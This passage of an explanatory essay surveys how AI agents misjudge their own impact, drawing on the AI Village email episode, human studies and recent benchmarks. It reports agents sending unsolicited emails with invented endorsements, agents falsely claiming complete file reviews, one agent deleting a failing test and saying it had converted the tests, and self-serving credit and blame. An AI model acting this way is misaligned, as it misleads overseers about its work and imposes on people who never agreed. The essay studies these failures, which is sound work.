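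When Pike did read it, he wrote on the social network Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." An agent watching only its inbox would never have found that post. Other recipients complained directly. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness.

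The timeline places van Rossum's complaint at 18:10 Greenwich time on Christmas Day, but the logs record Opus's email to him at 18:28. Unless another agent had written to him earlier, the complaint came later, probably the next day, when Binksmith banned unsolicited emails. The figures of 157 acts and one warm reply come only from the timeline. After the ban, the agents stopped sending the emails and wrote themselves a guide to kindness based on consent. The complaints may have persuaded them, but the ban would have ended the emails anyway.

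### Whether the experiment was worth the emails

Willison objects to Sage letting agents email strangers without human review, because this wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part. He doesn't object to the agents making mistakes, which anyone should expect. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, adds that the project achieved little relative to its costs. Its first goal was to raise money for charity, and the agents had raised $1,984 by late September 2025.

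Binksmith replied that the agents had emailed few people until recently and that the time wasted was probably minimal. Sage wants to learn how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, which requires them to contact people. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have told the agents sooner, during the poverty goal, to stop sending such emails. *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, donated $100,000 to the project. He sees this kind of experiment as a "qualitative benchmark".

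The episodes provide a record of agents misreading real people's answers, which is hard to get otherwise. But the invented endorsements were already in the drafts, so a human reviewer could have stopped those emails without losing much of that record. The organisers' guess that the emails wasted little time is reasonable for one email per person, though like the agents' tally, it leaves out what the recipients who didn't reply thought.

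### Gratitude for help that didn't help

An agent could get better evidence that it helped people by waiting for their answers, though people can be sincerely grateful for something that did them no good.

In the 1930s the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot set up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a programme to keep boys out of trouble. Psychologists sorted 650 boys from working-class areas of two Massachusetts cities into pairs with similar backgrounds and behaviour, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. For roughly five years, the counsellors visited about twice a month, tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

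The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men about thirty years after the programme ended. About two thirds of the treated men she found felt that it had improved their lives, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). A research assistant who interviewed many of them recalls in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some said they would have gone to prison without their counsellors.

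McCord (1978) reported in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* that the men who had had counsellors did worse than the control group. They were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have heart trouble or high blood pressure, and to have died before age 35. McCord was so surprised that she redid the analysis from scratch.

One of these findings now looks weaker. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, followed the men's deaths up to 2017, by which time 91% of the treatment group and 85% of the control group had died. In the matched pairs, men who had been given a counsellor were 1.05 times as likely to have died (margin of error 0.99 to 1.11), so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers did not re-examine crime, drinking or work. Two earlier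 follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, had found no effect on crime. How much harm the programme did is therefore debatable, but none of the follow-ups found the benefit that most of the men reported.

The men may well have been right that their counsellors were kind to them. But a man who says he would have gone to prison without his counsellor is making a claim about Y(0), his outcome without counselling. The best evidence about that was the life of his matched partner, who had no counsellor.

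### Developers who felt faster

Decades of fond memories might explain the men's answers. Software developers made a similar mistake about work they had only just finished.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. A random draw decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

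The measured figure also comes from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. They erred when judging how long the work would have taken without AI, and random assignment made that judgement unnecessary.

The 19% slowdown depends on how the results are averaged. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and got 19% with one method and 24% with another. AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is wide because no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

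The slowdown is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) used newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers, later tools | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later tools | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The comparison therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. The original developers' belief that they were working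 faster may since have become true, but it was wrong when they first reported it.

Self-reported gains from AI have grown as the tools have improved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't really need one.

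METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the smallest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. The survey also has the tenant agent's problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took it.

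### What users give a thumbs up

Many AI companies collect ratings from users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined what users of Anthropic's assistant Claude approve of. They used a model to flag conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that users form false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the assistant, or act against their own values. In some of these conversations Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution, and in others it scripted a user's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

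The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had led to actual harm. Ratings were again above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really their own. Many users in the low-rated cases expressed regret, for instance after sending a message the assistant had drafted and then feeling that "it wasn't me". Users can give advice a low rating once they have seen it go wrong, but those who still believe something false have no reason to. However, the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were identified, because regret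 was one of the signs used to classify them.

High ratings for risky conversations are poor evidence that those conversations did users good. Users chose whether to rate, and Sharma and colleagues think that rated conversations may over-represent problem cases. A rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. But high ratings for risky conversations don't necessarily lead to a worse assistant. Sharma and colleagues separately tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people prefer and helps to train assistants, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

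### What approval measures well

Ratings directly measure how people found an exchange, which matters in its own right. A tenant knows better than anyone whether the agent was rude, misunderstood the question or wrote in a language the tenant can't read. Complaints are especially useful for identifying failures like these. The agents learned more about their campaign from Van Rossum's one-word reply than they could have from their Sent folder.

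Approval is also useful evidence when people can see the result and little else could have caused it. Someone who had a broken spreadsheet formula five minutes ago and sees it work after the agent's correction is in much the same position as Holland's person at the light switch. When outcomes are slower and messier, people can still report facts. The developers' times were good enough for METR's trial even though they misjudged the speedup. So the tenant agent would do better to wait a month and ask all 200 tenants, including those who never wrote back, "Is your rent paid up to date?" rather than "Did I help?"

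## How an agent's judgement changes when the work is its own

An agent that gets no feedback can still judge its own work. People tend to be generous when they do this. Psychologists call it self-serving bias when someone takes more credit for successes than blame for failures, like a student who attributes a good mark to ability and a bad one to an unfair exam. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies of this bias and found a large average effect, which Coalson gives as 0.96 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.89 to 1.02.

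The evidence is weaker for the actor-observer asymmetry, the related idea that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. For example, a late driver blames the traffic, while the friend who is waiting blames the driver's laziness. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found an average difference close to zero, although psychologists had long treated the asymmetry as settled. It appeared for bad events and reversed for good ones, which looks more like self-serving bias than a general difference between actors and observers.

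Language models learn from what people write, so they could have picked up either habit. Researchers have tested how models rate their own work, how they assign credit and blame, and how accurately they report what they did. None of these experiments measured an effect on people. The tenant agent could rate its letters perfectly and report every one truthfully, and still not know how many tenants would have paid their arrears without a letter.

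### Rating its own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) gave models real bug reports from open-source software and asked for a patch, a code change to fix the bug. Each project has its own tests, so the researchers knew which patches worked. The model then rated how correct a patch was on a ten-point scale.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The researchers varied only where the patch being rated appeared. In the baseline, it appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest who wrote it. In a second version, it appeared as the model's own previous message. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single message.

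For patches by GPT-5, the model's ability to tell good from bad changed as follows:

| Where the model sees its patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, in the user's message | 0.99 |
| In its own previous message | 0.92 |
| In the message it is still writing | 0.89 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests higher than a randomly chosen one that fails, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the model always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. GPT-5 therefore got about 1 pair in 100 wrong in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated a patch straight after writing it.

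The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would have stayed the same if GPT-5 had added two points to every rating of its own patches. It fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones. An agent that uses such ratings to decide whether to try again would be most lenient toward failing patches, which are the ones it needs to redo.

Telling a model that it wrote something has much less effect. When the researchers presented a patch in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. This comparison covered ratings of risk, not correctness. The layout of the conversation isn't enough to cause the bias on its own either. When Claude Sonnet 4 saw GPT-5's patches laid out as if they were its own work, its AUROC remained 0.99. The bias was strongest when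 a model rated work it had actually produced, so models seem to recognise their own work in some way. The researchers suspect that committing to an answer influences the later rating, but they haven't established the mechanism.

Developers often test a grader on stored examples that somebody else wrote. The bias largely disappears on such examples, so the grader looks more reliable than it will be when judging its own work.

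Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others. Self-preference can be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. It can also come from familiarity, since models tend to score text higher when it is predictable to them, as their own text is. Neither explanation accounts for the results with the patches, because the text stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

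The two biases also need different remedies. Moving the work into a new conversation removes the cues behind self-attribution bias, and Khullar and colleagues consider this a fairly easy fix. But the text still has the model's style, so self-preference may remain. A different model would be a safer grader, although Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models also favoured the outputs of closely related models.

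The experiments involved a single patch and a single rating, on bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. Most of the ten or so models date from 2025 or earlier. How the bias behaves over a job with hundreds of steps is still unknown.

### Blame when the cause is unclear

A failing patch has a definite fault, but many failures don't. If a program times out, the server may have been slow or the agent may have chosen too short a limit. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the Ambiguous Failure Benchmark by having GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures like this, with instructions to leave the true cause open. Half involve a human user and an agent, and half involve one agent that plans and another that carries out the plan.

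Six models judged every account twice. One prompt told the model that it was the agent in the story, and the other that it was an outside reviewer. Each time it had to choose between blaming the agent and blaming something external, such as a vague request. The table gives the number of failures, out of 100, that each model blamed on the agent, calculated from the published results:

| Model | Human user: as the agent | Human user: as reviewer | Two agents: as the agent | Two agents: as reviewer |
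|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95 | 99 | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 94 | 43 | 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 96 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 96 | 39 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 80 | 35 | 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 77 | 92 | 32 | 53 |

Every model blamed the agent less often when it played the agent than when it was a reviewer. The accounts have no right answer, so this shows that the models were inconsistent, but not which verdict was fairer. Some inconsistency would occur anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. But random variation alone would change verdicts equally in both directions. In accounts with a human user, there were 22 cases where GPT-5 excused the agent when playing it but blamed it when reviewing, and 1 case of the opposite. In accounts with two agents, the split was 23 to 10, so more of the inconsistency there could be random.

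GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94 of the 100 cases with a human user. It rarely spared itself, but it also rarely blamed the user, even though it had written the accounts to be ambiguous. Li and colleagues don't explain this. If a contradictory request caused a failure, an agent with this habit would look for faults in its own work instead.

One sentence about the model's role shifted many verdicts, while a sentence about authorship barely changed the ratings of patches. This is probably because a patch contains evidence the model can check. When an account gives no definite cause, the model has little besides its role to base a forced choice on.

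The same researchers trained a small model, ReTAS, to give the same verdict from either role. They needed failures with a known cause, so they used a two-step task in which the first step retrieves evidence and the second answers a question from it. A failure is external to the answering agent if necessary evidence is missing, and is due to the agent's reasoning if the evidence is all there but the answer is wrong. ReTAS first writes down the explanation its role suggests, such as an excuse about missing evidence, then checks it against what the first step retrieved before deciding. Its training rewarded both a correct verdict about the cause and a correct final answer.

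On questions about company finances, ReTAS classified 71.2% of cases correctly, against 54.9% for the best of three larger models that had only received prompts. In 5.4% of cases, it excused itself when judging as the agent but blamed the agent when judging as a reviewer, against 13.5% for the best of the larger models. On database queries, it classified 61.4% correctly against 55.6%, but its rate of excuses was about the same as the best of the larger models, at 10.2% against 10.4%. ReTAS had also been trained on these tasks, and the others had not. Without the reward for correct verdicts, its rate of excuses rose to 16.8% on the finance questions and 27.2% on the database queries, so the training depended on known correct answers, which an agent that advises tenants seldom has.

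### When excuses turn out to be something else

Anyone running a group of agents could search the agents' records for self-serving blame. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tried this and at first seemed to find a lot of it. The study simulated a six-agent supply chain, from raw materials to the shop. Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, and any agent that raised an alarm could name the step it suspected.

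In runs where a different company owned each step, GPT-4.1 Mini identified the faulty step 37.2% of the time when the fault was at another company, but only 6.1% of the time when it was at its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar gap, 63.8% against 18.5%, and the agents appeared to be protecting their employers from blame.

But an agent at the faulty step finds the fault in the material that reaches it, so it naturally suspects an earlier step. Its position in the chain is a confounder, because position affects both whether the fault belongs to the agent's own company and how hard the fault is to trace. Arslan therefore examined runs in which one company owned the whole chain, so the agents had no other company to blame. Accuracy one step after the fault still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the fault had entered. When three companies shared the chain, the figures at matching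 positions were almost the same, so the agents no longer appeared to be making excuses for their own company.

A log full of agents blaming each other is therefore weak evidence of bias, because the agents may have seen different things. This does not weaken the results on patches or ambiguous failures, where the researchers kept the work the same and changed only how they presented it.

### Credit for shared results and borrowed ideas

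*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether agents claim more credit than blame. The study paired up 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, to play a game, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Each partner chooses one of nine places to look for food. Places farther out yield more, but a predator is more likely to attack there. The pair goes to the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result. Each partner then rates its own share of the credit or blame on a five-level scale from 0 to 1.

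People's share of the credit averaged 0.081 more than their share of the blame. For the agents the gap was 0.031, less than half as large but too consistent to be chance. The agents' gap was small partly because they gave the exact midpoint in 74% of their answers, while people used the whole scale.

The gap also came from different players:

| Player | Share of credit | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|
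| Person who chose the safer place | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Person who chose the riskier place | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Agent that chose the safer place | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Agent that chose the riskier place | 0.66 | 0.57 |

A cautious person has some reason to refuse blame, because the partner's choice pulled the pair towards the predator, so the human gap may not all be bias. The riskier agents don't have that reason, yet they claimed about two thirds of the credit for successes and accepted less of the blame when the risk went wrong.

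The agents' ratings did little to predict how they played. After the researchers controlled for the distance between partners' choices, agents with a larger credit gap did not give their partner's preferences noticeably less weight, whereas people with a larger gap still did. All the agents ran on one model, and the researchers used prompts to set their attitude to risk in most of the design, so other models may well behave differently.

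An agent can also credit the wrong party because it loses track of where an idea came from. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to existing tests of agents. Following the bad advice lowered success rates, in the worst case from 67.4% to 36.0% for one model. On a set of coding tasks, the paper also used a model to pick out claims explicitly attributed to someone ("I think", "the user suggested") and to check which of them concerned the wrong suggestion.

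In both models examined, agents presented an idea as their own more than twice as often when a user had suggested it as when they did the same tasks without the suggestion. The comparison was needed because an agent might think of the idea unaided. After one user proposed changing a particular function, the agent wrote that its "gut feeling" pointed to that function. In another case, the agent rejected the user's diagnosis with the words "Initially, I thought", and so took responsibility for the user's mistake.

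The second example is the opposite of self-serving, which suggests confusion about sources more than vanity. The wording may also just be a manner of speaking, and the counts rely on a model's reading of the transcripts. The confusion could still matter to an agent that keeps notes. Suppose a tenant mentions a hardship grant and the agent records it as its own idea. If the application succeeds, anyone who relies on the notes will credit the agent's judgement with something the tenant already knew.

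### Reporting work that never happened

An action can't make a difference if the agent never took it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents truthfully report what they did. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough to fit in each model's context window. The researchers checked the agent's final report against the log of what it had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

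Twelve models completed 1,140 runs between them, and in 67.9% of the runs the agent missed at least one file entirely. In those 774 incomplete runs, the agents described their coverage as follows:

| Description of the review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that it was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that it was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

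The researchers count the first two groups as misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users at least knew the review was partial. Requiring six of the models to hand parts of the job to helper agents led to more complete reviews. When a review was still incomplete, though, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

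These percentages do not apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce false reports. They also did not test how an agent describes somebody else's review, so the results show that agents misreport their own work, but not whether they describe it more favourably than somebody else's.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look finished. Reading every file is tedious, while claiming to have read them takes almost no effort. If a grader sees only the final report, admitting that some files went unread may even lower the score. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by adding impossible tasks to training and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models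 came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

Other false reports look more like honest mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the changes were missing from the pull request it was meant to update, where others would review them.

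The research organisation Transluce studied real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). It used a language model to search about 8,600 sessions for overselling, which covers false claims of completion, overstated certainty and hidden errors. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

| Source of the sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
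|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The totals in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* are lower than OverclaimBench's 80.4% partly because they are shares of all sessions, including those where the agent finished the job. The sixfold gap between the two collections is harder to interpret because their users and projects differed, but it suggests that no single rate describes coding agents in general.

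A wrong report can also mislead whoever checks it. In Arslan's supply chain, an auditor, itself a language model, had to find the faulty step from the agents' reports. In the GPT-4.1 Mini runs where no agent had suspected the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its success rose to 45.2% when Arslan deleted the clause in each report that named a suspect and kept the agents' observations. It did best, at 60.3%, when it read the original paperwork instead of the reports. When an agent had suspected the right step, however, deleting the clause lowered the auditor's success from 70.5% to 55.7%.

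## Inferring an effect from events that occur together

An agent that reports its work accurately still has to judge whether the work had any effect. The most readily available evidence is how often its action and a good outcome occur together. Psychologists have long studied how people interpret this kind of evidence, and researchers have recently begun giving language models similar tests.

### Contingency

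With one possible action and one possible outcome, every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Good outcome | No good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a | b |
| No action | c | d |

Contingency is the extent to which the probability of the outcome depends on the action. The standard measure is ΔP (delta-P):

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action) = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d).

Suppose 100 patients take a pill and 40 recover, while another 100 don't take it and 40 also recover. ΔP is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0, so the records are no evidence that the pill works. But someone who thinks mostly about the 40 people who took it and recovered may well conclude that it does. This is a causal illusion, the belief that an action works when the outcome is just as frequent without it.

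ΔP is the raw gap in outcomes between people who were helped and people who weren't, so confounding can distort it, as it did for the tenants. An agent should at least calculate ΔP, because doing so requires looking at the people who went without help.

### Why people see an effect anyway

*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of the group's experiments. A participant typically plays a doctor and sees the records of 20 to 100 fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. The participant then rates the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). Even when the experimenters set ΔP to zero, participants often rate the drug well above 0.

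The illusion is stronger when recovery is common, for example when 75% rather than 25% of patients recover with or without the drug. It is also stronger when most patients take the drug. Both conditions produce more patients who take the drug and recover (cell a), and people give these cases more weight than the other three kinds. If 80 of 100 patients take a useless drug and 80% recover either way, 64 patients will take it and recover. If 20 take it and 20% recover either way, only 4 will, though ΔP is zero in both cases.

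The Rescorla–Wagner model, a simple learning algorithm, has the same weakness. It adjusts the strength of an association after each case, according to how far off its prediction was. In a simulation, the model eventually learned that the drug did nothing, but it overestimated the drug at first, and did so for longest when both the drug and recovery were common. People still showed the illusion after 100 cases.

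To test whether people overrate a drug out of vanity when they give it themselves, Matute and colleagues paired each participant who chose which patients to treat with an observer who saw the same sequence of cases. The two groups formed similar illusions about the drug's effect. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants only a small supply of the drug, which forced them to use it sparingly. The size of the supply affected people's judgements more than whether they treated patients or watched.

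Acting therefore seems to matter mainly because people who want a good outcome act often. *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* reports a correlation of 0.42 between how often participants gave a useless medicine and how much control they thought they had. The illusion shrinks when experimenters tell participants to find out whether a drug works and to give it in about half of cases.

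### An agent with no untreated cases

An agent that helps everyone who asks has no cases in cells c and d, so the second half of the formula becomes 0/0 and the agent cannot calculate ΔP. If 140 of the 200 tenants it advised clear their arrears, the success rate with advice is 70%, but the rate without advice could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so ΔP could be anywhere from +70 to −30 percentage points.

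Even after advising 20,000 tenants, the agent couldn't calculate ΔP from its own cases, although it would know its success rate almost exactly. It could borrow a figure from elsewhere, such as a housing charity's estimate of how often arrears clear without advice, but the charity's tenants may differ from the agent's.

### Models that rate useless medicines

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave the drug-rating task to three models released in 2024. They generated 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 patient records in which recovery was equally common with and without treatment. Some treatments were invented, some had labels such as "Medicine Y", and others were alternative therapies or established drugs. The prompt usually cast the model as a doctor and asked it to give a rating from 0 to 100 without explaining it.

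| Model | Median rating | Mean rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above 0 as some degree of illusion, which is too strict. The scale had no option for inconclusive evidence, so an unsure model might well choose 50, which the prompt defined as "quite effective". The researchers also note that models may avoid the ends of a scale.

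The records could also be less conclusive than a ΔP of zero suggests. In the paper's example, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who didn't. (The paper's summary gives 80% recovery in both groups, which doesn't match the list.) With only six untreated patients, a sizeable benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed. A prior expectation that medicines work gives some reason to answer above 0, particularly for paracetamol and a fever. But the models rated invented and unnamed treatments slightly higher than real ones, if anything, so knowledge of real drugs doesn't explain the ratings. GPT-4o-Mini's typical rating of 76 is also hard to explain as caution.

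The study had no human participants, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than people. In the gambling study, non-gamblers gave a useless medicine an average rating of 57, but this is only a rough comparison because they chose which patients to treat and recovery was common.

The models only read finished records, as Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) state in an earlier paper with the same title. An agent that acts could do better or worse than these models. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) finds that adults are good at working out a hidden causal rule when they choose their own tests, including a kind of rule that adults often miss when they only watch. But those adults were trying to learn, while an agent that is trying to help will tend to act in nearly every case, which is when people are misled most.

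All three models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the task with newer ones. The closest work is *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with 100 people per task. In one task, participants read about two communities of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. The proportion of good deeds was the same in both communities (18 of 26 in the larger and 9 of 13 in the smaller). People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 12% of the time.

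Always choosing the larger community is reasonable for someone who starts with no view of either, because the longer record is slightly better evidence of good behaviour. That choice is harder to defend in a variant where the larger community had the slightly worse record (16 out of 24 against 9 out of 13), but GPT-5.2 still made it 69% of the time.

Another task is closer to an agent's situation. People and models read about two events that might be connected, such as a surge of emails and a later decision about a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.3, GPT-5 averaged 5.5 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.2. When Mai and colleagues changed the stories so that the order of events counted against a connection, GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.6. Its ratings evidently depended on timing, but it treated one event following another as strong evidence of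 a cause. Asking models to reason step by step brought their ratings closer to people's, but a difference remained.

### Knowing the principle and applying it

A model might overrate a useless medicine because it hasn't learned that the untreated patients matter, or because it has learned this but doesn't apply it. Carro and colleagues asked only for a number, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. This matters in practice because a reminder can help only a model that has already learned the principle.

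Models reason fairly well about possible causes when they are told what those causes are. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models the same questions that 48 students had answered about two independent causes of one effect. One test was "explaining away". Suppose either a grant or a new job can clear a tenant's arrears. If we learn that the arrears are gone and the tenant has a new job, we should think a grant less likely. Most models made this adjustment more strongly than people, who make it too weakly. Most models also avoided another human error, treating one cause as a sign of the other despite being told that the two are independent.

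The models did give less weight than people to causes that the problem didn't mention. Dettki and colleagues measured this with a formula that, for a single action, reduces to

P(success) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m),

where b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the success and m is the chance that the action produces it. The tenant agent's success rate is 70%. If b is 65%, the true rate without advice, then m is 1/7, which means that the advice rescues one in seven of the tenants who would otherwise have stayed behind. If the agent assumes that b is 0, m becomes 70% and its advice gets the credit for every success.

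Most models' answers fitted a lower b and a higher m than people's did. This wasn't necessarily wrong, because the problems gave no true probabilities and the models may have treated them as puzzles in which only the stated causes count. But an agent that ignored unstated causes would make mistakes, because its task description doesn't mention things like pay cheques and relatives' loans.

Many experiments on causal inference use a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. Under an "or" rule, any one of these objects is enough, while under an "and" rule they must all be there together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model agents reliably discovered "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, a bias also common in adults. A tenant agent with this bias could miss that its letter works only when the landlord also agrees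 to take part. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) finds that models do better at this kind of task when they show less confirmation bias, the tendency to favour tests that fit their current guess.

### Caution that depends on the question

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of models not applying their knowledge. It describes six situations in which a company's results improved alongside its use of AI but the AI may not have been the cause. In one, staff wrote reports 40% faster after the company adopted AI, but the company had changed its workflow at the same time. Okumura asked the model to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships" in one prompt, and to give management advice based on the same data in another.

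Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group. In a second run, the models gave their advice and then received one more sentence, asking them to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. The table shows the share of cautious answers:

| Model | Causal analysis | Management advice | Advice after the reminder |
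|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The reminder didn't mention confounders or comparison groups, so the models must have supplied these ideas themselves. They could state the principle but mostly left it out of their advice.

The contrast is less surprising given that the first prompt explicitly asked for a causal view. But one of the six requests for advice, about the faster reports, asked how the company should judge the evidence and didn't mention causes. All ten answers to that request from each of three models were cautious, as were four of Gemini's ten. The other five requests assumed that the company would go ahead, for instance by asking how to present the benefits at a meeting, and only 1 of the 200 answers to them was cautious. A question that leaves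 the decision open may be enough to prompt caution, though a single example is weak evidence.

Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution, but the study didn't vary the training. All the prompts were in Japanese and were about adopting AI. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura separately scored 50 of Claude's answers and agreed with its scores on 90% of them.

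An agent that has just finished a case is usually in the adviser's position. It has to decide what to do for the next tenant, and nobody asks whether its advice caused the last success.

### Experiments with a hidden cause

An agent that can run experiments can collect its own data as well as use the records it is given. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models would do this well. The agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven parts. It can try out designs on a total of 200 drones, in up to ten batches. It then submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones.

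The 14 scenarios contain traps. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas survive more often. The agent sees damage reports only from survivors, many of which have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes the drones easier to find, even though it looks sensible from these reports.

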